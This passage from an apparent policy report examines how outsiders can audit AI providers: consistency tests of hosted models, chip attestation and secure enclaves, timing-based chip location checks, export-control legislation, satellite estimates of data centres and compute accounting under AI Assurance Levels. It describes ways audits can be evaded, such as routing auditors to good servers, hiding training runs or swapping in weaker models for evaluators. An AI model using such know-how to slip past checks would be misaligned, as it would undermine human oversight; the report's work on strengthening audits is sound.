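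The comparison is much more precise if the host shares its seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare many answers statistically from checks in which both sides use the same seed. With the seed, the auditor can rerun a particular request and expect the same answer apart from small rounding differences, instead of sending hundreds of test requests.

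### Moonshot checks its own hosts

Developers of open-weight models have a commercial reason to test hosts, because customers blame the model when a host runs it badly. After releasing its Kimi K2 model in 2025, Moonshot published a tool that sends a host a fixed set of prompts asking the model to use outside software, such as a calendar or a database. According to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, EvalScope's documentation for a version of the tool, the tool compares when the hosted model calls the software, and what calls it makes, with the model's behavior on Moonshot's own API.

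Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later Kimi K2.6, reports that many of the odd benchmark results users had complained about came from incorrect settings for the randomness of the model's output. Moonshot then tested a range of hosts and found widespread differences from its own API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's results with another inference program. It mainly advises using newer versions of the chat template, the file that formats a conversation for the model. Neither the settings problem nor the template problem was related to the chips.

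The newer tool runs six checks. The first confirms that a host enforces the right settings, and the host must pass it before going on to the others. These include a quick reading test on images, a programming test and a set of hard maths problems that need very long answers. The long answers matter because some faults in memory and quantisation do not appear in short ones. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find mistakes before customers do, and it plans to publish a table of results.

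Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is judging its competitors against its own service. It has published most of the tests, which partly addresses this problem because a host can repeat them and dispute its score. The programming test is not public.

### Testing on GPUs when hospitals use TPUs and Trainium

Suppose the triage vendor rents a model that its provider serves on three kinds of chip. The auditor tests the tool on Nvidia GPUs, using 1,000 old intake notes from patients whom senior nurses judged urgent. The tool ranks 30 of them too low, a miss rate of 3%, plus or minus about one percentage point. On GPUs, this supports the vendor's claim that the tool misses fewer than 5% of urgent patients. But one hospital's requests go to TPUs and another's to Trainium, which the auditor did not test.

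| Conclusion from the GPU test | Does it hold on the other chips? | Evidence that would extend it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider trained the model as documented | Yes, if the parameters are the same | Model version on each platform |
| The vendor's software sends garbled answers to a nurse | Yes, if every hospital has the same software | The vendor's release records |
| The tool misses fewer than 5% of urgent patients | Not established | The same test on each platform |
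| The tool ignores instructions hidden in a note | Not established | The same test on each platform |
| The tool answers within two seconds | No | Response times from each hospital |

To compare miss rates, the auditor's best option is to send the same 1,000 notes through the two hospitals' own connections. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the result for each question so that testers can compare platforms answer by answer. The auditor could then ask nurses to review only the notes on which the platforms disagree. Sending 200 notes to each would be cheaper but a much weaker test. With 200 notes, a 3% miss rate is six patients, and a platform might miss ten by chance.

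An auditor who cannot test the other platforms has to rely more on what the provider discloses. If the provider named its platforms, the auditor would at least know that the test covered only one of three. The provider could also disclose its own results from comparing the three, with the number format and inference software used on each. A format that differs from the developer's release is a reason to require a new test. Identical formats give some reassurance, though Anthropic's compiler automatically moved a few steps to another format. A company can earn the transparency index's quantisation point without naming the chips.

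Routing information would let the auditor calculate how bad an undetected fault could be. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers and every urgent patient among them is ranked too low, a miss rate of 3% rises to 3.8%, and the vendor's claim still holds. At 16%, the share in Anthropic's worst hour, the miss rate could reach 18.5%. The claim holds as long as faulty servers handle no more than about 2% of requests. Without knowing the share, the auditor cannot put a limit on the miss rate. Sticky routing would also matter, because one hospital's requests could keep going to faulty servers while the average across all hospitals looked fine.

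An auditor can learn from change notices when a test result is out of date. Tests of Claude Haiku 3.5 on 1 August and 15 September would both have found no fault, despite more than a week of faulty answers in between. But a promise to announce significant changes might not have helped, because Anthropic regarded the change of 29 August as routine. A complete log of changes, which the auditor can later compare with complaints from nurses, would be more useful than notices of only the changes that a provider already thinks might matter.

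Behavioural testing can replace these disclosures when the claim is about the answers themselves and the auditor can use the customer's own route. The test must also be repeated often and be large enough to detect the smallest change that would matter. For a triage tool in steady use, testing a few hundred notes a week from each hospital would probably catch a serious decline sooner than any notice from the provider. Rare faults are much harder to find this way. A host that can tell the auditor's notes from the hospital's could also send only the auditor's notes to the good servers. The auditor would need the host's routing logs to rule that out, unless the chips sign a statement of what they are running.

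## Checking hardware and location by technical means

Many recent server processors and AI chips can sign a statement of what they are running, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the host's own account. Auditors can also estimate where a chip is by timing its replies, and anyone can estimate the size of a large data centre from satellite photographs. All three methods still require the auditor to trust someone, though often not the provider.

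### How attestation works

The manufacturer builds a unique secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private key from it for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. A valid signature therefore comes from a genuine chip, provided nobody has copied the secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an outsider can use this key to check a server's software:

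1. As the server starts, it measures each layer of software before running it, from the firmware to the application. The measurement is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the software. Changing one character of the software produces a completely different hash.
2. The auditor sends the server a new random number.
3. The chip puts the measurements and the random number into a report and signs it.
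4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks the random number to make sure the server has not replayed an old report. The auditor then compares every measurement with its expected value.
5. If everything matches, the auditor sends the test data, encrypted with a key that the server created when it started and included in the report.

The expected values must not come from the host alone. If a developer publishes its source code and a fixed way of compiling it, anybody can build the same file and get the same hash. One independent person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. Only Intel and AMD can rebuild the lowest layers of software on their processors, so the auditor has to trust them for that part.

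The triage tool's host could use attestation to prove that a server in autumn runs the same inference program and number format as the server the auditor tested in spring. The measurements would have to cover the model file and settings as well as the program. The certificate should also show the type of chip, which few hosts disclose.

Attestation covers only the servers that answered, at the time they answered. As with behavioural tests, a host could treat the auditor differently from the hospital, unless the hospital's software demanded a signed report before sending each note. Attestation also does not show which chips trained the model a year earlier. It would not have prevented Anthropic's faults in 2025, because the faults were in software that Anthropic itself had installed. But it could have shown when that software changed, since every update to the measured software changes the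 hash.

### What a trusted execution environment protects

Even if the right software starts, the cloud company owns the machine and might read its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory. The chip creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. No software, including the cloud company's, can read the key.

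According to Irregular, a security company that published a paper on the subject with Anthropic, the model's owner wants to protect its parameters, the customer wants to protect its data, and the cloud company wants to assure them both that it can't see either. In the hospital's case, an enclave could process the nurses' notes using the provider's parameters without the host reading either.

The enclave protects data only if the software inside it is trustworthy. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, which would let an administrator change the program after the chip had signed its report. Operators therefore disable remote login, restrict outgoing messages, and let the parties inspect the code.

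Inspection is harder when a model owner may not want to reveal all of its inference code and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, which includes ordinary matrix arithmetic but nothing that can send data out.

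The auditor must still trust the chip's manufacturer, the reviewers of the code and whoever verifies the signed report. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the enclave. A hospital can probably accept that risk, but a government auditing a foreign developer may not accept it if the chips and the cloud both come from the developer's own country.

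Attestation is also not available on every chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support this kind of protection. If that is still true, an auditor could not use attestation to compare all three of Claude's platforms.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first test of enclaves on Nvidia's H100 across two organisations. The nonprofit OpenMined ran the pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions.

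Each side first published fake material in the same format as its real material, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing any secrets. Both sides then read and approved the code. The enclave, on Microsoft's cloud, received the encrypted model and questions, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The pilot evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest on preparation and approval. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the main milestone, because neither organisation had entrusted real confidential material to the enclave.

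*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that Google had loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, into an enclave on a single H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own confidential questions about harmful content. The evaluators could not see the model's parameters, and the enclave was meant to keep Google from seeing the questions.

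Hiding the test questions matters because a provider that has seen them can train on them, even by accident. With an ordinary API, the provider receives every question in readable form. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in about half of 31 models.

The pilot still depended on trust in Google. Google could not rewrite its inference software using only open-source components in the time available, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code. Google disclosed this to AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied partly on Google for the proof that Google could not see AVERI's questions. Using an independent verifier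 would be a fairly easy improvement.

These results are not yet at production scale. The largest models run across many chips, and Trask, Messing and colleagues say their next milestone is clusters of H100s and B200s. The 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak information about a model. Nobody appears to have published an enclave audit of a leading model on a full cluster. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4, the assurance level that would rule out material deception by the company, not yet technically feasible.

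Ordinary use of these methods has advanced faster than their use in auditing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. A hospital using such a service could check the policy itself. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards.

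### Linking an audit to the model in use

Google's pilot protected a single test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove to customers that the model they use is the one the auditor tested.

The provider uploads its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor uploads encrypted test questions and code. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model and the test to one overall score. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a new enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model and the audit score. After a triage mistake, a hospital could prove which model had ranked the patient and how that model had scored in its audit.

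Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs instead of GPUs. The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, quantised to 4 bits to fit into memory, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
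| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a broad knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processor cores without one. Schnabl and colleagues also report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but according to their prices, this is the ratio for the ordinary processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. If the tool wrote 50 tokens for each of the auditor's 1,000 intake notes, the writing alone would take about seven and a half hours in the enclave and about four minutes on the GPU.

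Most of this overhead should disappear on newer hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to reduce it to perhaps fivefold, and Nvidia reports a slowdown of less than 5% on H100s.

Quantisation is a more lasting problem. The model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit version, though it also worked with a shorter context. In an optional step of the design, an enclave quantises the model and signs a statement that the small version came from the full one. The provider could then audit the small version, deploy the full one and present the audit as a valid approximation. The signature doesn't prove that the two versions behave alike, and these scores suggest they may not. The hospital's auditor should therefore insist on testing the version the nurses use.

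The design also requires everyone to trust the maker of the enclave hardware, which was Amazon for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on whichever maker they trust. But the model and the questions would then be in several enclaves, and a fault in any one could leak both.

### Timing a chip's reply

A genuine chip can sign the same report in Malaysia as in Inner Mongolia. To find out where it is, a trusted server at a known location can send it a random number, have it sign the number and measure how long the reply takes. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not from a computer nearer the server. The distance then has an upper limit:

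distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the realistic limit to about 1,000 km. Cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually closer.

The owner of a chip can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might only mean that the network is busy. Suppose a company in Malaysia claims to have Blackwell chips near Singapore. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. If the chips reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, they are not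 in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. If they take 40 milliseconds, an inspector has a reason to visit but no proof of smuggling.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to identify a country in most cases, but not a building. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, acknowledges in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the method is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is harder to fake. IAPS also considers a version that requires only new software feasible and relatively cheap. Developers had demonstrated the method on H100s by May 2026, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*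 (2026).

CSET also compared timing with in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software and other remote location checks. Its researcher Jacob Feldgoise explained the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). His team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up on suspicious results.

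Timing could also help the hospital check location. If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within 1 millisecond, it is within 150 km of that server, and so inside the EU. This would be better evidence than a region setting, which the host could fake just by changing a label. But the vendor cannot run the check through an ordinary API, because it has no way to address a particular chip. The host would have to offer signed replies and prove that the chip that signs them also processed the notes, which it could do with an attested enclave.

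### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Political demand for location checks comes mainly from export controls. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export.

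The *Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025), a bill in Congress, would change this. The 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. A looser committee version of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allowed a year and accepted several kinds of security mechanism, including periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit, and wants inspections at random or at very short notice.

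The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final package. Both chambers still had to pass the package before the bill could become law.

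According to Eastland, the bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. Allowing inventory monitoring could weaken the law considerably, because CSET judged inventory software insufficiently secure. A company might comply with a list of serial numbers that nobody has checked against the machines.

Nvidia acted before Congress, announcing on 30 November that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software collects readings from the servers and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but includes attestation only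 for the last two. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and it also plans physical inspections. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for companies that refuse. Voltgrid News found no start date.

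Smugglers are unlikely to install the software, so an investigator would have to look for chips that never report. That requires a list of every chip and its authorised site, which is why IAPS recommends combining timed replies with a central registry. Nvidia's delivery records contain much of this information. An auditor would want BIS or another independent body to have the list too, because Nvidia would otherwise be checking its own customers.

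#### Objections to tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later made the industry's objection harder to defend, but it did not show how reliably the software locates chips.

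The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that tracking features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund respond that checking location by timing a chip's replies protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. This is convincing for a basic timing check, which reveals the chip's distance from a server but nothing about the customer's work. It does not cover Fleet Intelligence, which collects other readings from each server and sends them to Nvidia. An auditor reviewing a neocloud would need to know what those readings include.

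Others expect the bill to cost American companies sales. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) compares it with a 1998 law that put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. The article's author, who voted for that law as a congressman, expects some chip buyers to switch to Chinese suppliers in the same way. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund predicts the opposite, because officials who can verify locations could approve more exports. Neither side has much evidence about how buyers would react. CSET's simulations compare the costs of different checks but don't estimate lost sales.

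Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what, however good the tracking technology. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's local customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs the customer's identity, rental contracts and usage logs.

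New US Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips have begun to address this gap. They took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. Chinese companies may therefore find it harder to rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia than they did when DeepSeek was training V4.

### Who controls the building

People with physical access to the hardware have defeated attestation, so a signed report is only as reliable as the protection around the machine that produced it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees fail if a chip's built-in secret leaks. A timed reply has the same weakness because it depends on the same kind of signature.

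The auditor then has to ask who owns the site, who can enter it and whether anyone independent monitors them. If a large cloud company runs the hospital's enclave in its own guarded data centre and has a SOC 2 report that covers physical access, the remaining risk is probably small. A model provider that runs the enclave in its own building could tamper with the chips, so the auditor would need access logs and perhaps a visit. The provider may therefore still have to disclose the building's address to the auditor before the auditor can rely on attestation instead of the provider's claims.

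The problem is greatest for export controls. A smuggler who has taken servers to Inner Mongolia has unlimited access to them, so a signature from those machines would deserve less trust than one from a supervised site. Timing and attestation should still catch careless smugglers and make evasion more expensive for the rest.

### Colossus 2 from above

Outsiders can learn the size of some data centres without the owner's cooperation. Satellites can photograph the long halls, electrical substations and rows of cooling units that the largest sites need, and the generators that many of them have. Local authorities may also publish building permits and pollution permits for the generators. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so an estimate of how much heat the cooling units can remove gives a good idea of how much power the computers can use. Photographs taken months apart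 show when the site grew.

Epoch AI uses images, permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of large AI data centres. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

An auditor can convert that power figure into a rough limit on compute. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling might double the H100's 700 watts to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so 946 megawatts would supply about 680,000 H100s. Their combined peak would be about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than six times the threshold for reporting a cluster under Biden's order. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over four days. Newer chips do more calculations for the same power, so the true capacity is probably higher.

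The estimate is useful for compute accounting because it does not depend only on the company's own records. If xAI gave an auditor a chip inventory that would use only 300 megawatts, the auditor would have good reason to ask what the rest of the site was for. But the photographs cannot show which chips are inside, who rents them, or whether they are used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Some capacity may also be idle.

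Smaller clusters are harder to find this way. The 90,000 H100s that could have stayed below the order's cluster threshold would need about 126 megawatts by the same arithmetic, and might share a building with ordinary cloud servers. A photograph of DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia could help an analyst estimate how many chips the site can power, but it would not show whether any came from a data centre in Malaysia.

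## What auditors should be shown: AI Assurance Levels and the UK roadmap

Satellite photographs and signed chip reports give outsiders some evidence about a company's computers without its help, but auditors need the company's own records to answer most other questions. The UK government and Brundage and colleagues have each proposed what auditors should be shown. The government's list is meant for AI systems of every kind and does not mention compute, hardware or location. Brundage and colleagues deal only with the most advanced developers, and they ask for more evidence about compute to support stronger audit conclusions.

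### The UK government's list

In its roadmap of September 2025, the UK government lists the information that assurance providers need:

- the requirements that define what the system does and where its use ends;
- inputs, such as training data, and outputs, such as answers to queries;
- the algorithm that generates the model, and the model's parameters;
- how the company oversees the system, and how it updates or repairs it after release;
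- documents that describe management and governance.

Auditors can assess some services from the documents alone, but for others they need a full view of the system's inner workings.

The list is adequate for many ordinary audits. An auditor checking whether a recruitment tool favours men needs its outputs and perhaps its training data, but not the total FLOP used to train it. Most organisations buy AI instead of building it, as techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) points out, so they have no training run to report.

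The government's reason for leaving out location is less clear. With everything on the list, the hospital's auditor could test the triage tool and read its change log without learning which country processes the nurses' notes. The change log might record a move to cheaper chips, but only if the host had told the vendor.

Besides secrecy and security, the roadmap gives several reasons why firms withhold information. Some firms put commercial delivery first or do not realise that their systems pose risks. Others have no established way to record information about their systems and store it where an assurer can reach it. This could easily affect compute records, because a company that deletes its job logs when a project ends cannot produce them later, even if it wants to. The government also thinks that firms fear sharing too much partly because nobody has made clear what assurers need.

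Its remedy was to set up a consortium to map those needs. The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium started work nine months later, in June 2026, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, one of the consortium's five workstreams will map the information that each type of assurance requires and identify what stops assurers from getting it. BCS describes the result as a first-year deliverable, so it may not appear until mid-2027.

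In September 2026, *One year on* (techUK, 2026) still described the map as under way. No draft appears to be public, so nobody outside the consortium can tell whether it will cover compute, hardware or location. The trade association techUK leads the consortium's Industry Advisory Group, which gives companies that build and buy AI a formal say in what they should hand over. The consortium will use the map to inform guidelines for firms that commission assurance, but the government has promised only to explore ways of putting such guidelines into practice.

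### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues start from the auditor's conclusion and define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). For each level, they list the access an auditor would need and the errors the audit could still miss. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and their readiness dates were current as of January 2026.

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
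|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access to models | Several versions through an API | Partial view of the internals, with safeguards removable | Full access to all models and training data | Full access, with tamper-evident logs |
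| Evidence about compute and hardware | The company's statements | Compute allocation records | Compute accounting with cryptographic records | Hardware attestation, chip tests and site inspections |
| Readiness | Possible now | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |
| What it can miss | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | Undisclosed runs, problems outside the samples | Collusion, compromised monitoring or chips | Entirely new ways of cheating |

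At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. If the company states that it trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the auditor can repeat the figure as the company's statement but has not verified it. The auditor needs no information about the chips to reach the conclusion Brundage and colleagues give as an example for this level, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

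At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, for example by repeating a sample of the company's own tests, interviewing staff in several departments and checking that the model under audit is the one customers use. The auditor also gets compute allocation records, which show how the company divided its chips among projects. If a project had 10,000 chips for two months and the auditor cannot match it to any model on the company's list, the auditor can ask what the chips were used for. But Brundage and colleagues still count undisclosed training runs as a blind spot at this level, because the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceptive. A company hiding a run could also leave it out of the allocation records.

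AAL-3 largely removes that assumption. The lead auditor stays for years, may examine any system or decision, and monitors compute use continuously. The evidence includes "proof of training", techniques for showing that a declared run produced a particular model. The auditor should then be able to detect most concealment, but a party that expected the company to exploit every loophole would still not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.

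Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for that sceptical party and suggest it might one day support an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Several audit teams, with no shared weakness that a cheat could exploit, would check signed reports from the chips and take some chips apart to look for tampering. They would also inspect buildings at short notice and offer rewards to employees who reported compute missing from the accounts.

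AAL-4 cannot work unless the company discloses its sites, because an inspector who arrives at short notice needs the address. Brundage and colleagues say little else about location. Their long list of information that companies might share includes hardware configuration and records of compute use, but not the location of the machines. Like the UK government, they would leave the hospital's auditor to ask separately which country inference takes place in.

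They recommend that every frontier developer have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2. A frontier developer could therefore meet the recommended minimum without showing an auditor any compute records.

### Why "nothing is missing" needs compute records

When a claim is about one system, the auditor has something to examine. To check that a triage tool misses fewer than 5% of urgent patients, the auditor sends it notes and counts the urgent patients it misses. The claim could still be wrong in ways this test doesn't reveal, but testing more notes would reduce that risk.

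If a developer claims to have no undisclosed training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, more tests of its known models cannot confirm the claim. This is the completeness problem. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the best-behaved product and treats it as representative of the company. The developer may also have research models, early versions for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

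A large training run has to use chips, and a company has a limited number of them. Compute accounting therefore estimates how large an undeclared run could fit into the capacity left over from declared work. For this, Brundage and colleagues list allocation logs, records of training runs, access controls, hardware configuration and a comparison of the company's declared compute with what its systems logged.

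Imagine a developer that controls 100,000 H100s for a year, or 876 million chip-hours.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 300 |
| Answering customers' requests | 400 |
| Research and small experiments | 110 |
| Repairs and idle time | 40 |
| Unexplained | 26 |
| Total | 876 |

At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, 26 million H100-hours come to about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor could rule out a hidden run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, but not one above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To rule out the smaller run, the auditor would have to reduce the unexplained time to under 4.7 million hours, about 0.5% of the total. Few companies are likely to keep records that good unless they know an auditor will ask for them.

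The type of chip and the number format also affect the answer. H100s run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so at the same utilisation the unexplained hours would be enough for a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The auditor could then no longer rule out a run above the American threshold. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 suggest that real 8-bit training is much slower than this, but the auditor would need to make that argument in the report.

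The table could be false even if it balances. The developer might have recorded a training run as customer traffic, so the auditor should compare the 400 million hours with the number of tokens the developer served and billed. The developer might also have rented another 20,000 chips through a subsidiary and left them out of the total. To find those, the auditor would need evidence from outside the cluster's logs, such as cloud invoices, electricity bills or a photograph of an undisclosed building.

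Brundage and colleagues observe that a company that cannot account for its own compute may not understand its own activities well. Gaps in the accounts therefore do not prove dishonesty, but an auditor should report them whatever the cause.

Even perfect compute accounts are of limited use, because some of the most serious events take hardly any compute. Brundage and colleagues mention an employee leaving a data centre with a model's parameters on a USB stick, and a small change that disables a safety feature. A developer could also make an existing model more dangerous with a short further training run, well below the threshold. The auditor would need access logs, change records and staff interviews to find any of these.

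### What evaluators have been shown so far

When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2026, outside evaluators were not getting compute records, and most had the same access as ordinary customers. The deepest access Brundage and colleagues knew of, at companies working with evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, consisted of API testing, some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, one staff interview and private statements from the company. They wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, received even basic documentation about training.

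They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. AAL-1 does not require compute records. Google's enclave pilot in August 2026 was not a step towards compute accounting either, because it was designed to keep the model's internals from the outside evaluators.

Evaluators also had trouble with undisclosed hardware. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes swapped in quantised or weaker models when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluators. Their account names no providers and relies partly on their own experience, so it is weaker evidence than a published investigation. Such swaps would still be a serious problem for an audit, because its report might describe a model that answered only some of the test questions.

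Companies could solve much of this by embedding auditors with at least the access of a normal employee. American regulators already do something similar at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. Many employees cannot see compute records, so the terms would also have to include access to the software that assigns jobs to chips at every site, and the right to keep copies or notes.

### Why publishing the figures is not enough

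Brundage and colleagues give three reasons why transparency alone, without outside audits, cannot support justified trust in frontier AI. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, outsiders need expertise to interpret them, and the public has no reason to believe companies that check their own work. They cite Boeing, which itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

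Publishing compute figures helps outsiders check a provider's claims, but only to a point. Outsiders could test DeepSeek's figures for V3 against one another but not against the cluster's logs, and publishing more totals would not have changed that.

A published compute total, even a rounded one, gives auditors a specific claim to test and makes it awkward for the company to give a different figure later. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a company's claims has little value if they are all trivial, and they want auditors to judge companies against laws and good practice as well as the companies' own statements.

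### When a company refuses access

Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against the company (an "adverse inference"). They would send disputes over access to independent arbitration so that a company could not use them to stall an audit.

They cite two standards for auditors of company accounts, the international ISA 705 and the American AS 3105, as established practice. The comparison is a bit loose, because under those standards an auditor whom a company prevents from getting evidence mainly qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. That is closer to saying the auditor could not determine whether there were other runs than to inferring that there were.

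Compute accounting allows a middle option, in which the auditor counts a refusal against the developer without accusing it of wrongdoing. Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips refused to hand over the logs for a site that had used 50 million chip-hours. The auditor could treat all of those hours as unexplained, which at 60% utilisation is enough for a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The auditor would then report that it could not rule out a hidden run above the American threshold.

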